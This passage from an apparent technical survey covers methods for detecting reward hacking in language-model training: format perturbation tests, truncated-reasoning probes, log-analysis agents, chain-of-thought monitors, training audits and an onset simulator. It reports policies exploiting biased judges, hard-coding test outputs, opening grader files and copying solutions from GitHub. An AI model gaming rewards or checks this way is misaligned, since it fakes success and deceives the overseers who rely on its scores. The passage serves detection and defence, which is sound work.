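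For each answer, a program produces five versions with a different format, for example with bullets in place of paragraphs, and five in which the content changes but the format stays. The format versions keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original, so that length does not interfere. The judge scores them all. With F as the average drop in score from changing the format and C as the average drop from changing the content, the test computes

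G = F / (F + C)

and flags the answer if G is above about 0.6. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

In an example from Akter and colleagues, the judge gives two summaries similar scores, 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, but people rate the first 5.1 and the second 7.9. The first is repetitive but heavily formatted, with F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or 1.63. The second has F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G is 0.35, and the test correctly flags only the first.

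G is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but it leaves that range when one kind of rewrite lowers the score on average and the other raises it. In the example, if F for the bad summary had been 0.10 instead of 0.31, G would have been 0.10/(−0.02), or −5, and the summary would have passed the test. The content versions are also paraphrases or extracts that must pass an automatic check that the meaning is still much the same. A judge that scores only meaning should therefore hardly react to either kind of rewrite, which makes G the ratio of two small, noisy numbers. A developer would do better to look at F and C separately.

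#### What the published figures measure

According to the paper's abstract, 78.4% of the episodes the test flagged were hacks (precision), and the test flagged 81.7% of the hacks (recall). These figures come from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes in 15 environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots.

The perturbations do not seem to have produced these two figures. The preprint by the same three researchers, Shihab and colleagues, reports both for a set of the same size but describes no perturbation test. In both the preprint and the final version, published at ACL 2026, the detailed results are for a combination of six detectors. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, and removing either one hurts performance more than removing any of the other four. The result therefore depends on the kind of reference score that a signal without a second judge is supposed to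 replace.

The final version adds an experiment on language models in which perturbations did play a part. It reports a headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of answers. These figures match the results for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the paper's eight pairings of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. These results, too, come from combining the stress test with a check on reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings.

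Other results in the paper better isolate the stress test's contribution. They are reported as F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The full combination scored 0.734, which fell to 0.694 without the stress test. A detector that used only answer length scored 0.534. The stress test alone caught 76.4% of the cases in which a policy exploited format, but only 14.2% of confident falsehoods, 11.7% of sycophantic agreement and 18.3% of invented citations. This gap is expected, since an invented citation, for example, raises a judge's score as much in a bullet point as in a paragraph.

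The correlation tracker caught about 70% of those other cases, but it needs human ratings. The tracker also appears to be the basis for the paper's claim that warnings come about three checkpoints before people notice a decline. On this evidence, the stress test is a reasonable way to confirm a suspicion that a policy is exploiting format, but it is much weaker as a general alarm.

### Cutting the reasoning short

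Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not reveal cheating, because a policy that cheats can still write plausible reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem. A cheating policy should therefore be able to earn its reward after very little reasoning, even if it goes on to write much more.

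Their test, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), works on one rollout at a time:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, for example after each quarter.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the policy has to answer at once.
3. Score the forced answers with the proxy reward. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and took the share that earned the reward.
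4. Plot this share against the fraction of the reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

Here are two invented rollouts:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Cheating | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

An honest policy and a cheating policy both earn full reward in the end, but the cheating policy could have earned most of it before it began to reason. The alarm threshold is the policy's average area before training, when the researchers assume it does not cheat.

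The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 models with four planted loopholes. Two were in the prompt: the disguised answer for mathematics and a hint with the solution for programming. The other two were in the scorer, which accepted any negative number as correct in mathematics and any program containing the word "else" in programming. To label the rollouts, they replaced the hint with a wrong one or rescored the answer without the loophole, and counted answers that then failed as hacks.

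For a three-billion-parameter model with a loophole in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. Reading the reasoning can fail when a loophole rewards negative numbers, because some policies reasoned correctly and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. When TRACE forced these policies to answer early, they also gave negative numbers and received the reward.

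During training, the average area rose sharply once a model began to hack and stayed flat in the clean run, even though the two runs had very similar KL and length curves. This makes TRACE the best supported of the signals that need no second judge for telling hacking from ordinary learning. It is less clear how early TRACE would detect the onset of hacking. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers began measuring F1 only after the hacking model had overtaken the clean one in reward. And if 5% of rollouts cheat and the areas are like those in the table, the average rises only from 0.28 to 0.31. An early alarm would have to count individual rollouts with a large area instead of relying on the mean.

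The test also works only if the policy reasons before answering. One small model learned to write "else" without any reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out. Memorisation could mislead the test too, because a policy that remembers a problem's answer can give it immediately. Problems memorised before training would raise the threshold and hide later cheating, while those memorised during training could cause false alarms. The test also takes considerable computation, since ten cuts with five samples at each require 50 forced answers per rollout. That is practical when a program checks the answers, but much less so when a judge must grade them.

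A simple text search is enough to detect some shortcuts. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the policy's shortcut was to copy a value from the prompt, and probing the model's internal activations added almost nothing to a text search.

### Reweighting old logs

A company can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how a new recommendation system would perform from the old system's logs, without exposing users to the new one. The method gives more weight to logged decisions that the new system would be likely to make, and it breaks down when the two systems differ too much. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, explores whether this breakdown could be used to detect reward hacking.

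The post's experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to play Wordle, in which players have a few turns to guess a hidden word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The flawed proxy reward gave more for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly. Only 156 words were allowed, so every probability could be calculated exactly.

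The weight of a logged game is the product, over all its turns, of

probability of the word under the new policy / probability of the word under the logging policy

and the effective sample size, as a share of the n logged games, is

(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

If the policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the result is also 1. If one game out of 2,000 has nearly all the weight, the result is about 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The author logged 2,000 games and decided in advance to treat any result below 0.05 as a breakdown.

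Seven attempts to get a policy to hack using GRPO failed, although the author made the proxy easier to exploit, rewarded longer games and finally removed the KL penalty. In the sixth attempt, the policy began to drag out its games to collect more yellow tiles, averaging six turns at one point, but by the end it was solving puzzles quickly again. The author then wrote a program that collects yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it. One of the resulting policies passed the author's test for hacking, but its true score hardly changed in two repetitions, and the author withdrew it.

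Three constructed hackers remained in the comparison. One solved 64.5% of its puzzles, up from 53.0% for the model it started from, but took so long that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The table compares the hackers with policies that had changed in other ways. Its last column gives the share of each policy's guesses to which the logging policy assigned the minimum probability, about one in a thousand.

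| Policy | Effective sample size | Guesses at minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, did not hack | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three hackers | 0.00 | 15–16% |

The effective sample size collapsed for every reward-hacking policy, but it also fell below the threshold for the policy that had truly improved, so an alarm based on it would have stopped the best run. The author also compared a reward-hacking policy with a harmless one whose weights varied about as much. Several of six statistics, including the effective sample size, separated the two. However, none tracked the difference between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it tracked distance from the logging policy, a requirement set in advance.

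The last column separates the groups better because the hacking policies chose words that the logging policy would almost never play. But the author noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and all three hacking policies had learned from versions of the same program. The column would miss a policy that hacks with ordinary words. Unusual words also do not by themselves imply a loss of quality, since the withdrawn policy had 12% of its guesses at the minimum and its true score had not fallen.

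Long answers would make the effective sample size even less useful. An answer may have 1,000 tokens, compared with a handful of turns in a game of Wordle, and each token multiplies the weight. If the new policy makes every token 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. The effective sample size over whole answers could therefore collapse after a small, healthy change.

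## Having an agent read the training logs

A text search finds only shortcuts that someone already suspects, and a curve such as entropy shows that answers have changed but not how. A log-analysis agent has to find the shortcut without being told what to look for. Wang and colleagues tested theirs, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), on the six hacked CHERRL runs, where they could compare the onsets it reported with the reference onsets.

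### What the agent sees and does

RHDA reads a copy of the log that contains the rubrics and each rollout's training step, prompt, output and score. The score is the proxy reward, divided by the run's maximum if that is above 1. Wang and colleagues removed the clean score, the bonus, the text patterns they had used to measure the shortcut, and the reference onsets, which leaves roughly what a developer would have in an ordinary rubric-based run.

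The copy may still be easier to interpret than a real log, because the planted bonus was always exactly half a point, and a real judge's bias would rarely show up so clearly in the scores. If the best answers scored 1.5 before rescaling, a perfect answer without the bonus has a rescaled score of 0.67, and every higher score must include the bonus.

The agent has four groups of tools:

| Group | Use |
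|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the rollouts of a chosen step, or a sample of them |
| Analyze | Check which words go with high scores, and look for signs of known shortcuts |
| Compute | Write and run Python programs for anything else |
| Reason | Record and revise hypotheses, set a level of suspicion, issue an alert |

It decides for itself which steps to examine, but its successful searches follow a common pattern:

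1. Sample answers from early, middle and late in the run.
2. Pick out a feature that late answers have and early ones lack, and treat it as a candidate shortcut.
3. Measure how common the feature is at several steps, to find one step where it is rare and a later one where it is common.
4. Examine the steps between these two more closely.
5. Issue an alert with an onset step, the evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence points to that step.

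If no hypothesis survives these checks, the agent stops without an alert.

The agent needs to read only a small part of the log. It can start with a 64-step bracket, check the middle, and keep the half that contains the rise. Repeating this narrows the bracket to a single step after six checks. This works only if the feature becomes steadily more common. When its share fluctuates, one misleading check can make the agent keep the wrong half, which is a reason to scan several neighbouring steps before deciding where the rise began.

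### A closing phrase located at step 91

In one of the medical runs, the biased judge rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". Wang and colleagues describe how RHDA, running on Qwen3.5-plus, searched this run's log. It first sampled checkpoints across the whole run and found that the "feel free" closing had become routine. It then counted the phrase at several candidate steps, found the stretch where the count rose, and scanned that stretch densely. RHDA flagged step 91, the reference onset, because the phrase was rare or absent before that step and persisted after it.

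No single answer would have justified this alert, because a doctor might well end a message that way. The phrase becomes suspicious only when a policy that rarely used it starts using it regularly and scores well for doing so.

Counting words was less useful in a run where the policy had learned to praise its own answers, because self-praise can be worded in many ways. The agent relied more on reading high-scoring answers and refining its description of what they had in common. It dated the onset to step 480, two steps after the reference onset.

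The same method can fail badly if the agent skips the middle of the run. During development, Wang and colleagues gave the log in which the policy overused the word "empower" to an agent using a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The agent mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly recognised the shortcut but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, whereas the reference onset was step 116. It had found when the shortcut was obvious instead of when it began, although its tools would have let it check the steps in between. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can be confident in a misdated alert, so its stated confidence is weak evidence that the date is right.

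### Results on the six runs

Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. They gave Claude Code the same files and told it to look for reward hacking. It could read the log and write Python programs, but it lacked RHDA's specialised tools and record of hypotheses. They ran it on three Claude models and, as a control, on Qwen3.5-plus, the model used in the best version of RHDA. Two simpler monitors read the policy's reasoning at fixed steps.

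The table gives each detector's predicted onsets, averaged over the repeats in which it raised an alert. The total error is the sum of the distances between the predicted and reference onsets.

| Detector | VerInstruct self-praise | VerInstruct lexical | VerInstruct format | HealthBench lexical | HealthBench tone | HealthBench self-praise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 | |
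| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 482 | 132 | 383 | 86 | 75 | 454 | 120 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 489 | 157 | 385 | 76 | 83 | 459 | 167 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 490 | 220 | 341 | 96 | 91 | 474 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 463 | 218 | 437 | 93 | 68 | 446 | 269 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 470 | 151 | 121 | 110 | 90 | 450 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 490 | 150 | 331 | 100 | 101 | 158 | 420 |
| Reasoning monitor | 332 | 169 | 283 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 217 (three runs) |
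| Reasoning monitor with score | 290 | 190 | 263 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 300 (three runs) |

All the agents extracted real information from the logs. Guessing step 200 for every run would give a total error of 964 steps, more than twice the worst agent's.

The format run accounts for 82 of the best version's 120 steps of error, and the other five runs average fewer than eight steps each. However, the format shortcut spread gradually, and RHDA's date of step 383 falls inside the reference interval of 301 to 443. If dates inside the interval count as zero error and others are measured from its nearest edge, the best version's total error is 11 steps, compared with 80 for Claude Code on the same model.

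Comparing RHDA with Claude Code is the fairest test of RHDA's tools and procedure, because both use the same underlying model. RHDA's lead in total error comes from the "empower" run, where Claude Code was 104 steps late and RHDA was 16 steps late. On the other five runs, Claude Code has the smaller total error, 94 steps against 104, because it came closer to the reference onset in the format run. If error is measured from the intervals instead, RHDA has the smaller total on those five runs, 11 steps against 21.

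Single large errors dominate the other totals too. Haiku's date for the medical self-praise run was 302 steps early, and Opus's date for the format run was 180 steps early. The median error, which is less sensitive to such failures, is 6.5 steps for the best version of RHDA, 14.5 for Claude Code with Sonnet, and 15 for RHDA on the other Qwen model. These results from six runs are good evidence that agents can date these shortcuts, but much weaker evidence for ranking the agents.

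### Monitors that read one step at a time

The reasoning monitors are simpler. For each of 16 evenly spaced steps, Qwen3.5-plus reads three examples, including the policy's written reasoning, and decides whether they contain evidence of reward hacking. A rule then selects the earliest suspicious step that later steps support. The monitors cannot choose other steps, count anything or compare what they read with earlier answers.

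Both versions missed all three medical runs, and the version that was also given the proxy reward had larger errors on the other runs. A high score on a polite medical answer isn't suspicious by itself, so adding the score does not replace a comparison over time.

The sampling would have limited even a perfect reader. In the run that ended at step 631, evenly spaced checkpoints are about 42 steps apart. If a fifth of answers use a shortcut, three random examples include at least one such answer only 49% of the time. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain three complete misses, because the shortcut was common by late in each run.

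OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to read a reasoning model's written thoughts during a frontier training run. This monitor was very effective at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks, and did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The model often wrote out its plan to subvert the task, but a policy that has drifted into ending every answer with "feel free to ask" has no such plan to write down. Step-by-step monitors are therefore better suited to detecting deliberate exploits than gradual changes in style.

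### Repeatability, cost and search budget

Wang and colleagues repeated the detection on four of the runs, leaving out the two with the earliest onsets. RHDA's predicted onset had an average variance of 62, or a standard deviation of about 8 steps. The standard deviation was about 7 steps for Claude Code with Opus, 8 with Sonnet and 14 with Haiku. The reasoning monitors' predictions varied far more, with a standard deviation of 164 steps without the score and 119 with it.

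An agent's dates can be consistent but wrong. Opus gave the most consistent dates across the four runs, which included the format run. Its average variance implies that its repeats on the format run had a standard deviation of at most 13 steps, yet their average was 180 steps early. Repeating a search reveals random error but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

| Detector | Tokens per run (millions) | Cost per run |
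|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 1.67 | $0.046 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 2.04 | $0.057 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 2.35 | $0.46 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 2.32 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 1.28 | $1.56 |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.10 | $0.003 |

RHDA is cheap mainly because its model is cheap. Opus processed fewer tokens and still cost over 30 times as much. All these costs are tiny compared with the roughly 2,000 GPU-hours that Wang and colleagues spent on training, so a team can afford to repeat the search several times. The published dates for RHDA are averages, so a single search will usually be somewhat less accurate.

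Wang and colleagues limited the agent's investigative tool calls to find out how much searching it needs. The agent could still issue an alert after reaching the limit. With very low limits, it placed the onset of hacking in the VerInstruct self-praise run and the medical tone run close to their final steps, much like the agent that chose step 631. In the format run, it usually raised no alert. Higher limits moved the estimated onset towards the reference interval in most runs.

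The improvement was not steady, however. In the "feel free" run, the agent dated the onset too early at some intermediate budgets, probably because it confused the closing with a general increase in friendliness or length. In the format run, the agent often chose a later date inside the interval when it had a larger budget, because the evidence there was stronger. More searching helps when the agent compares more steps, but it does not settle which stage of a gradual change should count as the onset.

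### What the six runs leave untested

Every run in the test contained hacking. CHERRL also produced two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, but Wang and colleagues did not include them, so RHDA's false-alarm rate is unknown. Searching both logs would cost about ten cents at RHDA's usual cost per run.

Some of the alerts suggest that false alarms could be a problem. For the medical tone run, one version of RHDA gave "verbosity inflation" as the mechanism, and Claude Code with Haiku gave "markdown formatting optimization". Answers often become longer and more heavily formatted in healthy runs too, so an agent told to look for hacking may report such a change even when the policy isn't exploiting anything. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports false positives from a much simpler automatic check, used on small reinforcement learning tasks, that warned of possible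 hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%.

The test also did not measure a detection delay. Wang and colleagues ran the detectors alongside training to avoid slowing it down, but they describe the detection as offline and retrospective, and they do not report the training step at which any alert went out. The "feel free" run might have been a favourable case for live detection, because the shortcut's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% within 18 steps, whereas the format shortcut spread far more slowly.

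A direct test would be to rerun the agent as the log grows. In a 600-step run, searching every 25 steps would cost about $1.10 in total and give the agent 24 chances to raise a false alarm.

Each run had one planted bias that left a visible pattern in the text, and all runs used the same policy, judges and training algorithm. A policy that learns to state falsehoods confidently, or to meet half of a compound criterion, leaves no pattern that is as easy to count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtler hacks may require richer comparisons of meaning or human auditors. The development run in which step 631 was chosen also used one of the six test logs, so the designers had seen at least part of the test material before they finalised the agent.

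#### Good dates with the wrong explanation

An agent can date the onset of reward hacking accurately and still misidentify the mechanism. In the medical self-praise run, RHDA on the larger Qwen model dated the onset only one step early but called the mechanism a "format template". In the "feel free" run, the best version labelled the problem "length inflation", although its evidence included the phrase "feel free". Claude Code with Sonnet was less accurate overall but described the mechanism well in both runs, as a "self-evaluative epilogue" and "feel-free-to-ask tail boilerplate".

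This can happen because several features change together. When a policy starts adding a paragraph of self-praise, its answers also become longer and more regularly structured, so any of these features rises at about the time the hacking starts. The date is then good enough for choosing a checkpoint, but the explanation could lead to the wrong fix, such as a penalty on formatting when the judge would still reward self-praise.

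A developer can test an explanation by changing one thing and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. *FARL* (2026), an automated pipeline for designing reinforcement learning setups, runs such tests. A language model examines the learning curves and individual attempts, proposes why training failed, and predicts what a change would improve. The pipeline then tests the prediction in a controlled comparison, specifying what changes, what stays fixed and how much training each side gets.

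### Agents and audits in other training runs

Few other log-analysis agents have a published test of whether their explanations are right. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough one in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. One language model then summarised 900 saved games from one run, first by game and then by training step, and another read the summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the policy's behaviour had changed.

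Yan and colleagues tested each hypothesis by showing a judge two short excerpts, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and asking which came later. If the hypothesis described a real change, knowing it should help the judge choose. They counted only 3 of the 14 hypotheses as useful, yet three developers of the game environment had rated the summariser's hypotheses as the most helpful of any source they saw. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which made hypotheses about long-term strategy harder to confirm. Even so, a developer should not accept an agent's account of a run just because it sounds plausible.

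A second method, which used a sparse autoencoder, did better. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Yan and colleagues ran the logs through a different model, Gemma 3, and grouped related features. By the same test, 26 of 29 groups were useful. One feature led them to a case of reward hacking in which the policy sent duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward. The policy had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Text searches confirmed both behaviours. The diary entries show that a behaviour can spread during training even if it isn't the one being rewarded.

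#### Audits during large runs

Companies that train larger models have described audits of their logs, but usually without measuring how many hacks the audits missed. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Avalon-M1*. They trained teams of agents on 147 task environments and examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days during the run. They do not state whether a language model read any of the sessions.

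Their checks fell into four groups: events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results; sessions lost to technical failures; suspicious commands, such as attempts to open the grader's files; and unusual scores. The score checks are easy to copy. When many sessions end on exactly the same score, the score may come from giving the same answer to every input. In a task to write a program that runs WebAssembly code, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74, which a program could get by printing "error" for every input.

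Zarov and colleagues also reconstructed what the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment had built. In a task to write a compiler, one submission that looked up stored answers scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Inspecting the highest scores reveals such a case immediately, whereas an average over all sessions could easily hide it.

The audits led to 305 fixes, many of them for crashes and grading errors rather than hacks. They also showed that hacking can start more than once in a run. After the team removed the solutions from the code history in one environment, the model fetched them from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in a later audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. For a run with many tasks, it makes more sense to date each shortcut separately in each environment, and to check again after every fix.

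Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular offline audits combined with a grader that works during training. For many coding tasks, the grader compares the successful and failed attempts at a problem. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external solution, it sets the reward to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run, but this counts only hacks that the grader detected, and with about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would still be 500 per step. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million cost of training the larger model, or about $330,000, although this also paid for judging the quality of honest solutions. RHDA costs much less because it reads only a sample.

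Random samples can miss hacks that occur in only a few tasks. In an audit of 4,352 rollouts, *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports four confirmed hacks, all from repeated attempts at one task. A random sample of 100 rollouts would have had about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the highest-scoring rollout from every task would be a better use of the same time.

Several teams have language models sort the suspicious cases. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) separates hacking from judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive rubrics, which all produce undeserved rewards but need different fixes. The audits in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also check the scorer by looking for nearly identical programs that received different grades. In *SearchArt* (2026), the auditor keeps a written guide to known hacks and adds new ones after each experiment. Such a guide should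 make known hacks faster to find, but an auditor that relies on it too heavily may miss new ones.

### Doing the search by hand

A person can follow RHDA's procedure with a text search and a spreadsheet if the log is detailed enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends saving each rollout in full, with the reward from each component and the version of the reward code. The version matters because a change to the reward code halfway through a run can look like a change in the policy.

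The audit then has six steps:

1. Read high-scoring answers from early and late in the run, preferably to the same prompts, and list what is new in the late ones.
2. Turn the most common new feature into a text search. Read about 50 matches and 50 non-matches to check that the search finds what it should.
3. Measure the share of answers with the feature at widely spaced steps, and find the interval in which it starts to rise.
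4. Measure it at closely spaced steps inside that interval, and apply a stated onset rule.
5. Compare the scores of answers with and without the feature to the same prompt. Then remove the feature from some answers and have the training judge score them again.
6. Read answers from before, during and after the rise to judge whether quality improved as well.

Suppose that a 600-step run ends with most answers offering further help. The share of answers with this closing is:

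| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2% | 2% | 3% | 9% | 58% | 94% | 96% |

The rise begins between steps 200 and 300, so the auditor measures every tenth step there:

| Step | 210–250 | 260 | 270 | 280 | 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2–3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Lyu and colleagues' rule, which requires a five-point rise at two consecutive measurements, puts the onset at step 280. The auditor measured 16 steps, as many as the fixed reasoning monitor reads, but located the onset to within ten steps instead of about 40. Someone who compared only the first and last answers would have had no basis for dating the onset before step 600.

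The number of saved answers limits how early a rise becomes visible. With 1,024 answers per step, a share of 7% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it stands out from a baseline of 2%. With 32 answers, the standard error is 4.5 points, and the auditor would have to pool several neighbouring steps. If no text search can identify the feature, someone has to label the answers by hand, ideally in random order and without knowing which step each answer came from, so that expectations about the onset do not influence the labels.

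When reading time is short, it is best to start with successful answers to prompts on which most attempts failed, because GRPO gives these answers the largest advantages. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this order on programming tasks, using policies that initially hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts. A stronger checker examined groups of attempts at the same prompt, starting with the groups that had the fewest passing answers, and training penalised the hacks it found. Hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three repetitions. When the checker took groups in random order, hacking was between 36% and 52% late in the run, even though the checker made about twice as many checks.

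That experiment tested how to suppress hacking rather than how to date its onset. The priority order helped only when the penalty gave a hack a lower reward than an ordinary failure. To date the onset, the auditor should use the priority order to find shortcuts and a random sample to measure how common they are. If hacks are most frequent among successes on hard prompts, estimating the share of hacks from those answers alone will make it too high and the onset appear too early.

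An auditor can check for false alarms by searching the log of a run that seems healthy in the same way, without knowing which log is which. If the auditor finds an equally convincing onset in that log, the pattern that looked like reward hacking is probably part of ordinary learning.

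## Warnings before hacking is visible

An auditor can find a shortcut in the log only after the policy has used it often enough to leave a pattern. Some newer methods aim to warn developers earlier by simulating the run before it starts, questioning checkpoints while hacking is still rare, or preparing a detector before hacking begins.

### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that forecasts the onset without training the target model. It ignores the model's weights. For each training prompt it keeps only three probabilities: that the policy's answer is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. A simulated training step has three parts:

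1. Select the prompts that the planned recipe would use at this step.
2. For each of them, draw as many answers as the recipe specifies, at random from the prompt's three probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities of every prompt, including those not selected.

The update has the form

S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B)

where S(t) is the table of probabilities at step t and B is the batch of simulated answers. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that each prompt's three probabilities add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens behaviour that a prompt already produces. The term β adds behaviour that training on other prompts has encouraged.

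Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and does something else 79% of the time. If α multiplies correct answers by 1.1, hacks by 1.5 and the rest by 1, and β adds 0.005 to hacks, the three entries become 0.22, 0.02 and 0.79. Dividing by their sum, 1.03, gives 21.4%, 1.9% and 76.7%, so the hack rate almost doubles in one step. On a prompt where the policy never hacks, multiplying by α leaves the hack probability at zero, but adding β raises it to about 0.5%, which is how hacking spreads between prompts in the simulation.

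The software applies the same idea to log-odds instead of probabilities. It tracks Δ, the change since the start in ln(p correct / p other) and ln(p hack / p other), and updates it by

Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + η × (A ⊙ Δ(t) + b)

where η follows the recipe's learning rate, and A and b do the work of α and β. (A smoothing term also averages each change with earlier ones.) The simulator calculates A and b from the batch after weighting each answer by its advantage within its group, as GRPO does.

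Deng and colleagues fit the simulator to the logs of real runs, so that it gives high probability to the recorded shares of correct, hacking and other answers. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes, which differ in model size, order of prompts, number of answers per prompt and learning rate, among other settings. In 305 runs, the policy could hack by writing the function that tested its own program, and in the other 20 it could hack by hard-coding the outputs of example tests shown in the prompt. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total.

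#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with one recipe. They then forecast the onset of hacking for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times and taking the median onset under their 50% rule. The forecasts differed from the real medians by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the target recipe to forecast five others gave an error of 23.5%. The rank correlation between forecast and real onsets across recipes was also higher for SimHack, at 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five runs.

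Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. The researchers split each recipe's ten real runs at random into two groups of five, used one group to predict the other, and tested SimHack on the same held-out group. When one group hacks early, the other tends to hack late, which inflates the error of the five-run forecast and makes it a weaker baseline than it sounds. If medians behaved like averages, a forecast at the centre of the ten runs would have half the error of the five-run forecast, or about 11.8%, so SimHack is about as accurate as this test can measure.

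Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a low learning rate. This is probably because no run reached 50%, so every onset was recorded as the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A cautious developer would care less about the median than about an early percentile, such as the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset. SimHack had almost no advantage in forecasting such a percentile. Its average loss, which penalises forecasts that are too late more than those that are too early, was 0.079, against 0.083 for the five runs.

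The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each, and each further simulation takes almost no compute. But the simulator also needs starting probabilities for every prompt, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers in total. That is as many as 17 of their average training runs produce, although the same answers can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same policy.

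#### What the simulator is good for

The forecast is most convincing when used to compare training recipes. Across eight orderings of the same problems, the forecast and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. This may be because it leaves the hard problems for late in the run, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. Sampling more answers per prompt also made hacking start earlier, presumably because the policy then finds rare hacks sooner.

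The term β can also help developers choose which prompts to inspect, because it estimates how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises hacking on the others. The highest-ranked prompt in one environment was to count the ways to colour a grid. The policy's program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Such hard-coding was much rarer in that environment than honest programs that passed only the example tests, yet it eventually dominated training. A developer who inspected only the most frequent failures would have missed it.

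A SimHack forecast requires reference runs in which the hack occurred, a detector that labelled it, and a new recipe that draws on the same pool of prompts. SimHack can therefore estimate how long a loophole will take to dominate a run only if the loophole is already known.

### Why the starting hack rate is not enough

Measuring how often the untrained policy hacks would take much less compute than running the simulation, and it predicts the onset tolerably well when nothing else changes. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, where only the rewarded word differed, each doubling of a word's starting frequency above about 1% moved the takeover three to five steps earlier. But Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy reached the onset at very different steps when they changed the order of prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers.

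The wording of the prompt can affect how early a hack takes over. In Prime Intellect's experiments rewarding the word "silver", the word took over at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 64 without that instruction. In a larger model, it took over at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Mentioning metals may have made the word more likely even though the model was told to avoid them, but each condition seems to have had only one run, so the difference could be chance.

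Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a more general explanation. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, which let them calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the scorer always accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

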